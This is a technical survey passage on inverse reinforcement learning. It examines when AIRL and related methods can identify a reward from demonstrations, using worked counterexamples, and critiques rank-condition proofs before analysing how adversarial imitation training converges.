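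At this point Fu and colleagues infer that all successors of a state have the same potential. This is correct if transitions are deterministic, because each action has a single successor and the expectation is that successor's potential. But if transitions are random, only the expected potentials after each action have to be equal. For example, an action that leads to a potential of −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability has the same expected potential as one that always leads to a potential of 0.

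The third premise, the decomposability condition, is used only after this inference. If all successors of a state share one potential, then linked states have equal potentials. If all states are linked, Φ is therefore a constant c. Then r′ = r − (1 − γ)c, and subtracting a constant does not change the policy under any transition law.

Theorem 5.1 is missing a necessary assumption, that transitions are deterministic. Gleave and Toyer add it. Their proof allows random transitions until this step, where determinism first becomes necessary. Fu and colleagues also prove a separate theorem, that AIRL's g equals the true reward up to a constant. That theorem does assume deterministic transitions, so this gap doesn't affect it.

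Cao and colleagues give the shortest counterexample to the unrestricted version. In it, every state leads to every other with some probability, and the expert has only one action. All states are linked, but the expert's behaviour fits any reward because it has no choices to make. They remark that the original condition leaves the role of actions unclear and is too weak on some readings. The theorem can also fail when the expert has a real choice in every state.

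### A three-state example

Consider an example with three states and a discount factor of 0.9. From every state, the action "flip" leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability, and the action "middle" leads to state 2. The true reward is 1 for each step spent in state 3 and 0 elsewhere, written (0, 0, 1).

The actions have the same effects everywhere, so V(s) is r(s) plus a constant. A flip leads to a state worth 0.5 more, on average, than state 2. The flip's Q-value is therefore higher by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the expert flips with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.45) ≈ 0.61 in every state. This probability depends on the rewards in states 1 and 3 only through their average, which is the same for (1, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5), so both rewards produce the same policy.

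All three rewards are state-only and all three states are linked, so Theorem 5.1 would make them interchangeable everywhere. They are not. Change the environment so that "flip" always leads to state 3 and "middle" always leads to state 1:

| Reward in states 1, 2, 3 | Probability of "flip", source | Probability of "flip", target |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), the true reward | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.61 | 0.50 |
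| (1, 0, 0) | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Between the first two rewards, Φ is (−0.5, 0, 0.5). Φ averages 0 after a flip and is also 0 after "middle", so the averages agree, as the proof requires. Each successor still has a different potential.

To find what AIRL returns here, suppose training has reached its desired state, in which the learner matches the expert and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. Then g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) must equal log π(a|s) on every transition that can occur. A flip can end in state 1 or state 3, and log π is the same either way, so h(1) = h(3). The same equations make g(s) − h(s) equal in all states, so g(1) = g(3). The comparison with "middle" fixes the remaining difference at 0.5.

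So g is (0.5, 0, 0.5) plus a constant, and h is the matching value function, (9.93, 9.43, 9.93). Then f is log 0.61 = −0.49 for every flip and log 0.39 = −0.94 for every "middle".

In this example, the decomposability condition leaves AIRL exactly one answer, which is wrong, and more data or longer training would not change it. Even a discriminator that starts from the true reward and its true value function will move away from them. With those values, it outputs 0.61 for flips that land in state 3 and 0.39 for flips that land in state 1. Where the coin lands should not affect the output, because the expert and the learner produce both outcomes equally often.

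### A condition that suffices

Cao and colleagues replace linking with a condition on what the actions can do. From their formula, a state-only reward fits the expert's policy if and only if some function v satisfies, for every state and every pair of actions a and b,

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ( E[ v(s′) | s,a ] − E[ v(s′) | s,b ] ).

Any such v yields a reward, so the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if v is. The demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant if constants are the only functions whose expected value at the next state is the same under every action, from every state. If another function has this property, adding it to v gives a different reward with the same policy.

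In the three-state example, the function (−1, 0, 1) passes this test because its expected next value is 0 under both actions, so the reward isn't identified.

If we add a third action, "right", which always leads to state 3, the expected next value of that function under "right" is 1, so only constant functions are left. The expert then chooses "right" 49% of the time, "flip" 31% and "middle" 20%. The ratio of "right" to "middle" shows that state 3 is worth 1 more than state 2, and the ratio of "flip" to "middle" then shows that states 1 and 2 are worth the same. These demonstrations determine the true reward, but AIRL's discriminator still can't reach 1/2 everywhere, because "flip" and "right" can both lead to state 3 and the expert chooses them with different probabilities.

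Cao and colleagues also prove that linking is enough when transitions are deterministic, or when each state offers as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. The three-state example had three possible next states but only two actions until "right" was added as the third.

The failure arises because the coin, fair or biased, has the same odds in every state. If the odds differed between even two states, only constants would pass the test. When transition probabilities are drawn at random, only constants pass in almost every case, even with two actions. This helps to explain why AIRL with a state-only reward did so well in the 2017 experiments on random 16-state environments. Those environments had four actions, so the expert's choices give 48 equations for 16 unknown values, and the demonstrations almost certainly determined the reward.

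In some environments, though, the structure prevents demonstrations from determining the reward. Suppose part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of anything the agent does. Any function of the weather then has the same expected next value under every action, so the expert's behaviour can't reveal whether it likes rain. This ambiguity matters only in a target environment where the agent can influence the weather.

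### Two experts with one reward

Recovering a reward that may depend on the action takes more evidence, such as demonstrations from a second expert with the same reward in a different environment. Cao's formula gives one expression for the reward from each expert. Setting the two equal produces a linear equation for each state-action pair, with the experts' value functions as unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that the solution determines the reward up to a constant if the two environments are "value-distinguishing", meaning that no non-constant pair of value functions could produce the same shaping term in both.

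That property is awkward to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a computation. Stack the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, with one block of rows for each action a, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ contain the transition probabilities of the two environments. With n states, the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the result has rank 2n − 1. Full rank, 2n, is impossible because a constant can always be added. (This is a different condition from the one on the rank of P − I, which others have put forward as an equilibrium proof for AIRL.)

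We can add a second expert to the three-state example with its two original actions, and give this expert a biased coin that lands on state 3 seven times in ten. If the reward depends only on the state, the two experts' demonstrations determine it. The true reward predicts that the second expert flips 65% of the time, while (0.5, 0, 0.5) predicts 61% and (1, 0, 0) predicts 57%. If the reward may also depend on the action, the demonstrations don't determine it, because the matrix has rank 4 and rank 5 is needed. A potential that is equal in states 1 and 3 but different in state 2 produces identical shaping in both environments, so it can't be detected by changing the coin's bias.

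The second expert can also share the first one's environment but have a different discount factor. Rolland and colleagues show that this identifies the reward under exactly the same condition that identifies a state-only reward from one expert. A second discount factor doesn't identify the reward in the three-state example, because the three rewards imply equal flip probabilities at any discount factor. An expert with a deadline can help similarly, because its policy changes as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues give the corresponding rank condition for a reward that doesn't change over time, when the reward at the deadline is known.

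Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward when part of the state evolves independently of the agent and of the rest of the state. They also point out that predicting behaviour in one target environment doesn't require identifying the reward fully. If a third expert in the target environment would add no information about the reward, every reward that fits the first two experts gives the right policy there. This condition can also be checked by comparing ranks.

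In their 2022 experiments, the rank was always 35, the number required for identification, in 100 random environments with 18 states and five actions. In a 400-state grid with random winds, the reward was never identified, but rewards recovered from four experts under different wind distributions gave the optimal policy under a new distribution. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552, but identification required 799. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities made it identifiable, including its additive constant.

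### Approximate transfer from finite data

All these conditions assume exact knowledge of the experts' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that they can be badly misleading when the policies are estimated from a finite sample. Its example has two states, 0 and 1, and the experts receive a reward of 1 in state 1. In the first environment, the actions make no difference. In the second, they make a difference of size β, but only in state 0. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But when β is tiny, both experts act almost at random, and the true reward with its sign reversed explains their behavior nearly as well as the true reward does.

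The mistake changes the agent's behavior in a target environment where state 0 always leads to state 1, and an agent in state 1 can stay or leave. A soft-optimal agent stays 66% of the time with the true reward and 36% with the reversed reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of the angle between subspaces. In each environment, the shaping terms form a subspace of the space of rewards, and one expert determines the reward only up to a term in that subspace. Two experts in different environments determine it up to a term that lies in both subspaces. Small errors in the data change the recovered reward only a little if the subspaces meet at a wide angle, but a lot if they are almost parallel. Both subspaces contain the constant rewards, so the first principal angle between them is always zero, and the relevant angle is the second, θ₂.

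They call a reward ε-transferable if, in every target environment considered, its soft-optimal policy loses at most ε of the true objective, reward plus entropy. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the recovered reward, that reward is ε-transferable to every transition law with

ε = ε̂ / ( ησ sin²(θ₂/2) ).

The constants η and σ measure how strongly the entropy bonus curves the objective. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times worse. For a reward learned from a single expert, a second theorem bounds the loss in target environments close to the source, where closeness is measured by the largest angle between the two subspaces instead of the second angle.

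These bounds are very weak as numerical guarantees. With the usual entropy bonus, the factor between ε̂ and ε grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). For two actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the product of just two of its terms is about 2 × 10¹². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. The effect did go in the predicted direction in their windy grid experiment, where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds widened the angle, and the recovered rewards then transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with permuted actions.

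Since different environments are informative, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose which of several environments the expert demonstrates in next. A robotics lab can easily change the friction or mass of an object, whereas each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. The method first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment whose optimal policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

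After n rounds, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, and the rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In experiments by Villin and colleagues, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantee assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the expert's degree of randomness is known. If the expert deviates from this, the guarantee includes an extra error term. The method also can't supply information that the environments lack. If every available environment had a fair coin, for example, the difference between states 1 and 3 would remain undetectable.

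### Keeping the whole set of rewards

Another response to ambiguity is to compute the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that fits the demonstrations, and postpone choosing one. For agents that need a single reward, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose the set's centroid, its average member, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. They derive explicit formulas for the centroid for three kinds of expert: a strict maximiser, a soft-optimal expert and the noisy expert of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

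These centroids are easy to compute because they depend only on the expert's policy and on which states it visits, but this is also a weakness for transfer. In the three-state example, the expert visits every state and behaves identically in each, so a reward based only on its policy and visited states cannot distinguish state 3 from state 1. The centroid is a reasonable compromise between the candidate rewards, but it adds no evidence about which of them is true.

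Experts who make mistakes can supply some of that evidence. An optimal expert who never takes a detour reveals only that the detour is no better than the usual route. If another expert takes the detour and is known to lose at most a small amount overall, the detour can't be very bad. Poiani and colleagues showed in 2024 that such data shrink the feasible set when an optimal expert is also available, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), which does not assume one is available.

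Their experts are ordinary reward maximisers who fall short, with no entropy bonus. Each comes with a declared bound εₖ on how far below the optimum its return lies. A reward r is feasible if some function v of the state satisfies two sets of linear inequalities:

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γE[ v(s′) | s,a ] for every state and action

(1 − γ)E[ v(s₀) ] − (expert k's average reward) ≤ εₖ for every expert k

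The first line makes v an upper bound on the return any policy can achieve. The second keeps each expert within its declared distance of that bound. Each new expert adds a constraint, so the set never grows, and it strictly shrinks if the new expert spends enough time on state-action pairs that no earlier expert visited and its declared bound is small enough. Kim and colleagues also prove that experts who are all far from optimal can together narrow the set to rewards under which the truly optimal policy is optimal, if their mistakes cover the right state-action pairs.

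They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, where each expert knew only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the optimum under the recovered reward. As the number of experts rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method. With a maximum-entropy baseline, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because the baseline gives high reward to whatever the experts did often, including their shared mistakes. Their method also beat the baseline on a small language model learning arithmetic tool calls from five experts, each competent with one tool.

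A constant reward would have scored a perfect zero on the grid measure because it makes every policy optimal, and constant rewards always belong to the feasible set. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the feasible reward that most favours the experts over a deliberately poor baseline policy. This excludes constant rewards, but the recovery theorems and the test cover only the source environment. The declared bounds are another weakness, since a bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward and one that is too loose excludes very little. When nobody knows how suboptimal the experts are, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data.

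## The rank condition offered as an equilibrium proof for AIRL

Fu and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 holds only when transitions are deterministic and all states are linked. Two papers from 2024 replace linking with a condition on a single matrix. The proof based on this condition has a gap in every environment, because the matrix leaves out what individual actions do. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer the condition as a reply to critics of AIRL's recovery proof, including Cao and colleagues. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that large environments meet it almost automatically. If both papers were right, AIRL would recover a state-only reward nearly everywhere, without anyone having to inspect the transition law.

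The "algebraic equilibrium proof" in the first paper's subtitle refers to a "potential equilibrium", in which the potential separating the recovered reward from the true one has the same value in every state. This is neither a saddle point of AIRL's objective nor a fixed point of its training. Both papers assume that training has already produced a reward whose optimal policy is the expert's, so they don't address whether training produces such a reward.

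### The argument

Let r be the true reward and r′ the recovered one, both state-only, and let Φ = V − V′ be the difference between their soft value functions. (Both papers write f for Φ.) The proof starts as Fu and colleagues' does. Since r and r′ yield the same policy, their difference b(s) = r′(s) − r(s) satisfies, for every state and every action,

b(s) = γE[ Φ(s′) | s,a ] − Φ(s).

The next step is new. The authors average each state's equations over the actions, weighted by the expert's probabilities. Let P be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that the expert moves from s to s′ in one step. With n states, the averaged equations are

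b = (γP − I)Φ,

where I is the identity matrix and b and Φ are columns of n numbers.

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. Each row of P sums to one, so P − I turns any constant vector into zero, and its rank is at most n − 1. The paper's condition is that the rank equals n − 1, which means that P − I turns only constant vectors into zero. The paper then lets γ approach 1, on the grounds that reinforcement learning commonly puts most weight on long-term reward. It argues that the solutions of (γP − I)Φ = 0 approach constant vectors in this limit, so Φ is constant, b is constant too, and r′ equals the true reward up to a constant.

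Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also make a smaller mistake. They define the optimal policy as the one that always takes the best action, and say that two Q-functions with the same optimal policy can differ only by a function of the state. This is false under their definition, because the best action is the same whether the Q-values are 1 and 0 or 5 and 0. It is true for soft-optimal policies, which the paper uses elsewhere, so the first equation still holds.

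### Solving for the potential

For any γ below 1, γP − I is invertible. Each entry of PΦ is a weighted average of the entries of Φ, so no entry of PΦ can exceed the largest absolute value in Φ, even in absolute value. Multiplying by γ shrinks the entries further, so γPΦ can equal Φ only if Φ is zero. The rank of γP − I is therefore n, and the theorem's opening premise, that it is n − 1, never holds with discounting, however close γ is to 1.

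Invertibility counts against the theorem. For any reward change b, such as +7 in one state and −3 in another, Φ = (γP − I)⁻¹b satisfies the averaged equation. With discounting, the equation therefore excludes no state-only reward.

If γ is exactly 1, the rank can be n − 1, but then the proof solves the wrong equation. The equation is (P − I)Φ = b, where both Φ and b are unknown. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou correctly call this system non-homogeneous, but take Φ from the homogeneous version, where b = 0. That would mean r′ already equals r, which is more than they set out to prove. For any other b that has a solution, Φ is a particular vector plus an arbitrary constant, and the particular vector need not be constant.

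The equation excludes little at γ = 1. If the rank is n − 1, a standard result on linear systems gives a solution for every b whose average over the states, weighted by how often the expert visits each in the long run, is zero. None of these b is constant except b = 0.

The algebra correctly shows that, at γ = 1, the rank condition makes any two value functions for the same reward and policy equal up to a constant. A known reward therefore fixes the relative values of the states for that policy. Inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, from behaviour to reward. To show that the reward can be recovered, the proof would need the separate equations that it averaged together.

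### What averaging removes

With k actions there are nk equations before averaging. Subtracting two equations for the same state eliminates b(s) and leaves

E[ Φ(s′) | s,a ] = E[ Φ(s′) | s,b ]

for each pair of actions a and b. These are the action-by-action conditions from the previous section, and they are the only restrictions on Φ. After averaging, a single equation per state remains, and all it does is give the value of b(s) for whatever Φ one chooses.

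In the three-state example with the coin, the expert flips 61% of the time in every state, so each row of P is (0.305, 0.39, 0.305), and P − I has rank 2, as the condition requires. Yet the rewards (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) produce the same behaviour. Here Φ is (−0.5, 0, 0.5), which averages to zero under every row of P, so b = −Φ = (0.5, 0, −0.5). This is true at every discount factor, so the ambiguity remains as γ approaches 1.

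This failure can also occur in a deterministic environment. On the checkerboard from the previous section, each move goes to an adjacent square. A soft-optimal expert gives every move some probability and can eventually get from any square to any other, so the rank is n − 1. But the expert's behaviour still does not determine the rewards of white squares relative to black ones.

By a standard result on Markov chains, rank(P − I) equals n − 1 exactly when there is only one closed class, meaning a set of states that the expert can't leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. The condition therefore concerns where the expert can end up, and it can hold even if the expert never makes a choice, as with a passenger on a circular railway.

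Zhang, Liu and colleagues have an example of their own in which all states are linked but the rank condition fails. The matrix P has the rows (1, 0, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 0, 1). The middle state can lead to all three states, which links them, while the two end states lead only to themselves. P − I has just one non-zero row, so its rank is 1 instead of 2. (Any three-state example has to look like this, apart from the order of the states and the exact probabilities in the middle row.)

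Whether this P leaves the reward ambiguous depends on the actions that produce it. Suppose the expert can deterministically go left, stay or go right from the middle state, and chooses each a third of the time. In the end states, all three actions stay put. Equal probabilities in the middle mean the three states have equal soft values. Each state's soft value is its reward plus log 3 plus γ times that common value, so the three rewards must also be equal. The demonstrations thus determine the reward up to a constant, even though the rank condition fails.

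Now suppose that the expert has only one action, which moves it from the middle state to a random one of the three. P is the same as before, but the expert has no choices to make, so its behaviour fits every reward. The same P can therefore occur when the reward is fully determined and when it is completely undetermined, so no condition on P alone, including one on its rank, can be both necessary and sufficient for identification.

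This rules out the stronger claims in the second paper. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou write that the rank condition and a constant potential are "both necessary and sufficient" in their proof. They also write that Fu and colleagues' decomposability condition becomes the rank condition in their formulation. The matrix from the earlier paper satisfies one condition and violates the other.

A rank condition on a different matrix does work. Let T_a be the transition matrix of action a, and stack the differences T_a − T_b for all pairs of actions vertically. Cao and colleagues' condition for a state-only reward is equivalent to this stacked matrix having rank n − 1. In the coin example, every row is (1/2, −1, 1/2) or its negative, so the rank is 1.

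| Environment | Rank needed (n − 1) | Rank of P − I | Rank of stacked differences | Reward determined up to a constant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three states with a coin | 2 | 2 | 1 | No |
| 8 × 8 checkerboard, adjacent moves only | 63 | 63 | 62 | No |
| Two absorbing ends, three certain actions | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Two absorbing ends, one random action | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 30 × 30 grid with an outer wall | 899 | 899 | 899 | Yes |

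The checkerboard falls short by one because giving its two colours different potentials goes undetected, just as adding a constant does. The outer wall removes this freedom in the last row.

### A random transition matrix

A learner usually doesn't know the transition law P, so it can't check the rank condition. In the second paper, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou therefore treat P as random. They give each row a flat Dirichlet distribution, under which all lists of n probabilities that sum to one are equally likely. One can draw a row by taking n independent exponential random numbers and dividing each by their sum.

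Their theorem describes the singular values of P − I, which measure how much the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. For large n, with high probability, one singular value is exactly 0 and the other n − 1 differ from 1 by at most order n^(−1/4). They conclude that the rank is n − 1 and that no other singular value is close to 0.

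If every entry of P equalled its average, 1/n, then P − I would have one singular value of 0 and n − 1 singular values of 1. The random deviations from 1/n form a matrix whose largest singular value is about 2/√n, by an estimate in the paper's proof. Adding a matrix shifts each singular value by at most the largest singular value of the added matrix, so all but one of the singular values of P − I lie within about 2/√n of 1. That is 0.07 for 900 states and 0.04 for 2,500. The published bound is looser because its proof uses a symmetric version of the matrix. In the paper's simulations with 900 and 2,500 states, one singular value is also at 0 and the rest are near 1.

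Chafaï (2007), in *The Dirichlet Markov Ensemble*, had already proved that for these matrices the singular values of √n·P converge to a quarter-circle distribution, and conjectured from simulations that its eigenvalues spread evenly over a disc. Bordenave, Caputo and Chafaï (2008), in *Circular Law Theorem for Random Markov Matrices*, proved the conjecture for a wider family, in which the exponential numbers can be replaced by others with a bounded density and finite variance.

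The rank result doesn't need any of this machinery. If all entries of P are positive, the expert can get from any state to any other in one step, so there is only one closed class and the rank is n − 1 for every n. The theorem also gives the size of the margin, but the margin, like the rank, has nothing to do with the reward. In the coin example, the singular values of P − I are 0, 1 and 1.007, almost exactly what the theorem predicts for a large random matrix, yet the reward is still ambiguous. A process with 900 states, random transitions and a single action also satisfies the theorem, but demonstrations in it provide no information about the reward.

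The flat Dirichlet prior is also a strange description of most environments. In a 30 × 30 grid, an agent can move to at most four neighbouring cells, so at least 895 of the 900 entries in each row of P are zero, but the prior makes all 900 positive. Chafaï's simulations suggest that in such a random chain the influence of the starting state shrinks with each step by a factor of about √n, or 30 for 900 states. The agent's position after one move would therefore barely depend on where it started, whereas walking from one corner of the grid to the opposite one takes 58 moves.

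If the expert moves up, down, left and right equally often, and stays in place when it hits the outer wall, the non-zero singular values of P − I range from about 0.003 to 1.99. So the margin claimed in the theorem is missing, yet the reward is determined up to a constant. In the coin example, the margin is present but the reward is undetermined.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou do allow for some prior knowledge of obstacles. In their extension, if a state is near an obstacle, a fixed fraction of the entries in its row are zero, and the rest are random as before. The theorem still holds if this affects only a few rows, or more generally if the change to the matrix has low rank. When they simulated a maze with one and two barriers, the singular values moved further from 1 as the total width of the barriers grew. They explain that a wide barrier is no longer a low-rank change, and they list this as a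 limitation of the theory in their conclusion.

The simulated barriers depart only mildly from the prior compared with a real maze. Only transitions into the barriers have zero probability, and the agent can still jump from any free cell to any other. With ordinary step-by-step movement, nearly every entry in every row is zero. The rank is still n − 1 in such a maze as long as there is a single closed class, but the random-matrix theorem is no longer the reason.

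Even if the prior were realistic, it would describe environments outside the scope of AIRL's recovery theorem. In a deterministic environment with k actions, each row of P has at most k non-zero entries, so a P without zeros requires either as many actions as states or random transitions. With 900 states and four actions, the transitions must be random. AIRL's f depends only on the current and next state, so it then generally can't equal the expert's advantage.

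### What remains of the result

One conclusion of the second paper is nearly right, but for a different reason than the one it gives. Under Cao and colleagues' condition, demonstrations almost always determine a state-only reward if at least two actions each have their own randomly drawn transition law. This argument works only if the randomness is in the separate actions. It also covers only what an ideal method could infer from perfect knowledge of the expert's policy, so it does not guarantee that AIRL's g will be that reward.

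More recent work doesn't rely on the rank of P − I. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) limits AIRL's recovery of the reward to deterministic environments where the true reward is state-only. The transition graph must also meet connectivity and coverage requirements, and training must have reached an exact saddle point. With random transitions, the lecture note also requires a completeness condition on the transition law, which AIRL can't enforce.

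Villin and colleagues likewise use matrices that record which directions in the space of rewards matter in each environment. In their experiments, they score a candidate environment by a log-determinant, which accounts for every direction that matters there, not just the one earlier demonstrations covered least. In the coin example, only one direction matters, the average reward of states 1 and 3 relative to state 2. A second environment with a differently biased coin would add the missing direction, although P − I already had the required rank in the first.

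The failed proof also matters for interpreting AIRL's poor results in new environments. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou conclude that the condition on the environment is "naturally satisfied" and attribute inadequate transfer to the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. Both papers recommend one algorithm for recovering the reward and another for training on it. The algorithm may well matter, and their experiments can support that recommendation without the theorem. But a reward may also transfer badly because the demonstrations did not determine it, and changing the algorithm would not then recover the missing information.

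## Whether adversarial training reaches an equilibrium

The recovery theorems in the last two sections assume that the learner already matches the expert. GAIL and AIRL have to reach that match by training a policy and a discriminator against each other, which can fail in three ways. The game may have no saddle point, where each model is the best response to the other. The learner may still differ from the expert at a saddle point. Or there may be a saddle point where the learner matches the expert, but alternating updates never converge to it.

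The function xy is the standard example of updates that never settle. One player picks x to minimize it and the other picks y to maximize it, so the only saddle point is (0, 0). If both follow their gradients continuously, they circle that point at a constant distance. Their average position over a full circle is (0, 0), which is why many convergence theorems concern averages. If they instead take finite steps at the same time, they spiral away from the saddle point.

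### Occupancy measures and network weights

In terms of occupancies, GAIL's objective is

Σ ρ_E log D + Σ ρ_π log(1 − D) − λH(π).

This objective is concave in D for a fixed learner. For a fixed D, it is convex in the learner's occupancies ρ_π, because the entropy term is convex and the rest is linear. The set of possible occupancies is also convex, because a learner that tosses a coin before the first step to choose between two policies has the average of their occupancies. With finitely many states and actions, and D kept slightly away from 0 and 1, a standard minimax theorem then guarantees a saddle point.

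If λ is zero, the desired state is a saddle point. When the learner's policy matches the expert's, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, and every policy scores the same against it. If λ is positive, a learner facing D = 1/2 does best by maximising entropy, so the saddle point moves. In the drinks machine example, the expert chooses tea with probability 0.8. With an entropy bonus of λ = 0.1, the learner chooses tea with probability 0.76 at the saddle point, and the discriminator outputs 0.51 for tea and 0.45 for coffee.

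Training adjusts network weights, however, and the game is not convex-concave in those. Even without a network, the learner's problem is not convex in its action probabilities. Suppose the learner reaches a reward only by turning left at two junctions, each time with probability p, so that it arrives with probability p². Averaging the policies p = 0 and p = 1 gives p = 1/2 and an arrival probability of 1/4, whereas averaging their occupancies gives an arrival probability of 1/2. The gradient is zero at p = 0, so gradient updates don't change a policy that never turns left. Networks make this worse for both players, since two sets of weights that compute the same function can average to a set that computes a different one.

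### Convergence theorems

Four papers from 2019 and 2020 study gradient methods for a general form of the game, in which the objective is the expert's return minus the learner's, usually with a penalty ψ on the reward. The discriminator chooses the reward to make this difference large. GAIL's logarithmic loss corresponds to one choice of ψ.

*On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) makes the weakest assumptions and obtains the weakest result. It proves that alternating stochastic gradient steps converge at a sublinear rate to a stationary point when the reward is linear in a fixed set of features. A stationary point is a fixed point of the updates, but it need not be a saddle point. For example, if only the end of the corridor can carry reward, the learner that never turns left is stuck at a stationary point that is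 not a saddle point.

Their other theorem concerns finite data and uses the R-distance, the largest amount by which the expert outscores the learner under any reward in the chosen class. If the learner is nearly optimal on n recorded trajectories of T steps, its true R-distance exceeds the best achievable by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√(nT). This guarantee covers the policy and assumes the optimisation has already succeeded.

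In *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019) restrict the environment to linear-quadratic control. The next state is a linear function of the state and action, the cost is quadratic in both, and a policy is a matrix K that sets the action to −Kx in state x. The game is still not convex in K, but for a fixed cost the only stationary policy is the optimal one. If the cost regularizer ψ is strongly convex, they prove that the game has a unique saddle point and that alternating gradient steps converge to it. Bringing the squared gradient norm below ε takes at most C/ε steps for some constant C. Under a further regularity condition, each step close to the saddle point shrinks the remaining distance by a constant factor.

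The step sizes must let the cost change fast enough relative to the policy for the convergence argument to hold, but not so fast that the learner may lose control of the system and the system's state may grow without limit. Both requirements can be met when the smallest allowed cost weights are large enough.

Cai and colleagues say that this saddle point recovers the optimal policy and reward, but their argument sets ψ to zero, while the uniqueness proof needs ψ to be strongly convex. If the learner matched the expert under such a ψ, the discriminator's optimal cost would be the one that minimises ψ, and the expert is generally not optimal for that cost. For example, in the one-dimensional system x′ = x + u, an expert whose cost weighs x² twice as heavily as u² has a K of about 0.73. If ψ is 0.1 times the squared distance of the two weights from (1, 1), K at the saddle point is about 0.69.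 Even with ψ at zero, as they note, the expert's policy may be optimal for several costs, and the saddle point gives only one of them.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, allow two-layer networks for both the policy and the reward. After T iterations, the expected R-distance is of order 1/√T, plus a bias from the penalty. The guarantee applies to a mixed policy, which picks one of the T policies at random before each episode and follows it throughout. Mixing averages the policies' occupancies, so the guarantee holds even if the individual policies keep cycling. It does not cover the last policy, which a practitioner would normally keep.

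The proof keeps the weights close to their random starting values, where a very wide network is almost linear in its weights and the reward's side of the game is almost concave again. The width has to grow as the sixth power of the number of iterations, T, so making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many iterations and a network about 10¹² times as wide. The proof also requires that the transition law be linear in a (possibly infinite) set of features, and that the expert not concentrate its visits too heavily where the learner rarely goes.

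Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, drop the assumption that the transition law is linear. They assume finitely many states and actions and an objective that is strongly concave in the reward's parameters, which a suitable ψ can ensure. For all four policy-gradient methods they study, the learner's worst-case objective approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√T. A regularised form of trust region policy optimisation improves the rate to 1/T and needs on the order of 1/ε² samples for accuracy ε, while the other methods need 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁴.

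This algorithm runs an inner loop of reward updates before each policy step, so the learner always trains against a nearly optimal discriminator. Chen and colleagues say that practitioners rarely use such schemes because the inner loop takes a lot of computation. The guarantee is again about the policy. Under any reward in the class, the expert outscores the learner by at most ε plus the largest value of ψ.

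### GAIL's training as differential equations

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, study the updates directly. They let the learning rate shrink to zero, so that training becomes a pair of differential equations, and they treat the policy and discriminator as arbitrary functions instead of networks. With D as the probability that the data came from the expert, the equations are

dD(s,a)/dt = ρ_E(s,a)/D(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)/(1 − D(s,a))

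dπ(a|s)/dt = −d_π(s) A(s,a).

Here t is training time and d_π is the learner's state occupancy. The learner's cost at each step is log(1 − D) + λ log π, and A(s,a) is the extra total cost of taking action a instead of following the policy.

At the desired state, the first equation gives 2ρ_E − 2ρ_E = 0, so the discriminator does not change. In the second equation, log(1 − D) is −log 2 everywhere and drops out of A, leaving only the entropy term. Luo and colleagues conclude that A is not zero when λ is positive. In that case, the desired state is not a fixed point of the training dynamics, and even a learner that starts there drifts away.

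Their proof contains an error, but correcting it strengthens the result. The proof averages the entropy term over the first action, even though A(s,a) fixes that action as a, so their formula wrongly implies that a process with a single state has no drift. Keeping the action's own term, λ log π_E(a|s), gives A = 0.28λ for tea and −1.11λ for coffee at the drinks machine, so the learner moves from tea towards coffee. If every state offers the same number of actions, the only expert without this drift is one that chooses uniformly at random.

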